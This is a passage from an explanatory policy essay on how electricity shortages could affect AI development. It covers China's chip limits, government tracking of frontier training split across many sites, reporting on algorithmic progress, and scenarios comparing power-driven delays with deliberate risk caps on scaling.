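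China has the electricity for AI but lacks the chips to use it fully. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. An American power shortage would therefore help China much more if it also began making or importing enough advanced chips. Until then, much of the benefit would go to countries that can buy American chips and power them quickly, such as the United Arab Emirates.

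### Keeping track of training at many sites

Governments that want to oversee frontier training can start by monitoring the few data centers able to do it. But if scarce power leads developers to split training runs across smaller sites, a rule that covers only very large data centers could miss those runs.

Spreading training across many sites may hinder government oversight less than it seems. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing for frontier training, however many buildings they use. A government can track their chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and could share that information to detect customers who split their rentals among several providers. The sites would also be hard to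 build secretly, since they would still be large and would need a lot of new fiber between them.

Rules based on a company's total computing would therefore work better than rules based on the size of each site. Reinforcement learning could make even company-wide rules harder to apply, because it needs less communication and so can use smaller sites and ordinary links. Transformer quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, as saying that researchers still understand this kind of training less well.

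A power shortage could also shift progress toward software, which inspectors can't see from outside. A developer with a fixed number of chips might improve its models quickly while its data centers looked the same in satellite images. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI is doing, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide computing power between experiments and automated researchers. Those reports would matter more if construction slowed.

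### A limit that nobody chose

When a power shortage starts and ends depends on when a region runs out of grid connections and when a new transmission line or power plant opens, not on how dangerous the models are. A shortage could slow a careful developer in Wisconsin while a careless one in Texas goes ahead, or it could end just as researchers discover a serious problem.

Governments or companies could design a limit that responds to evidence. Gan compares rules that fix how developers divide their computing with rules that cap the monthly risk of catastrophe. A fixed division makes the dates of AI milestones predictable but lets the risk vary with how well safety research goes. Under a cap on risk, the dates vary instead, because developers have to slow down for as long as their models remain too dangerous. In one plan in Gan's scenario, a developer uses all its computing for safety research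 in the first year and then follows its original path, reaching every milestone a year late. Because its stock of chips has grown, it can follow that path with a smaller share of its computing and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as the scenario assumes. A developer that waited a year for a transformer would be delayed just as long without doing this extra safety research.

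A deliberate limit on AI scaling would be much harder to put in place, because nobody can yet reliably measure the monthly risk from a model, and competing companies and countries would have to trust each other to obey. A power shortage slows construction without any agreement or inspectors. It might even make a later agreement easier by giving negotiators time to work out how to verify one. But relying on a shortage would be risky, because developers and governments are spending heavily to end it as soon as they can.
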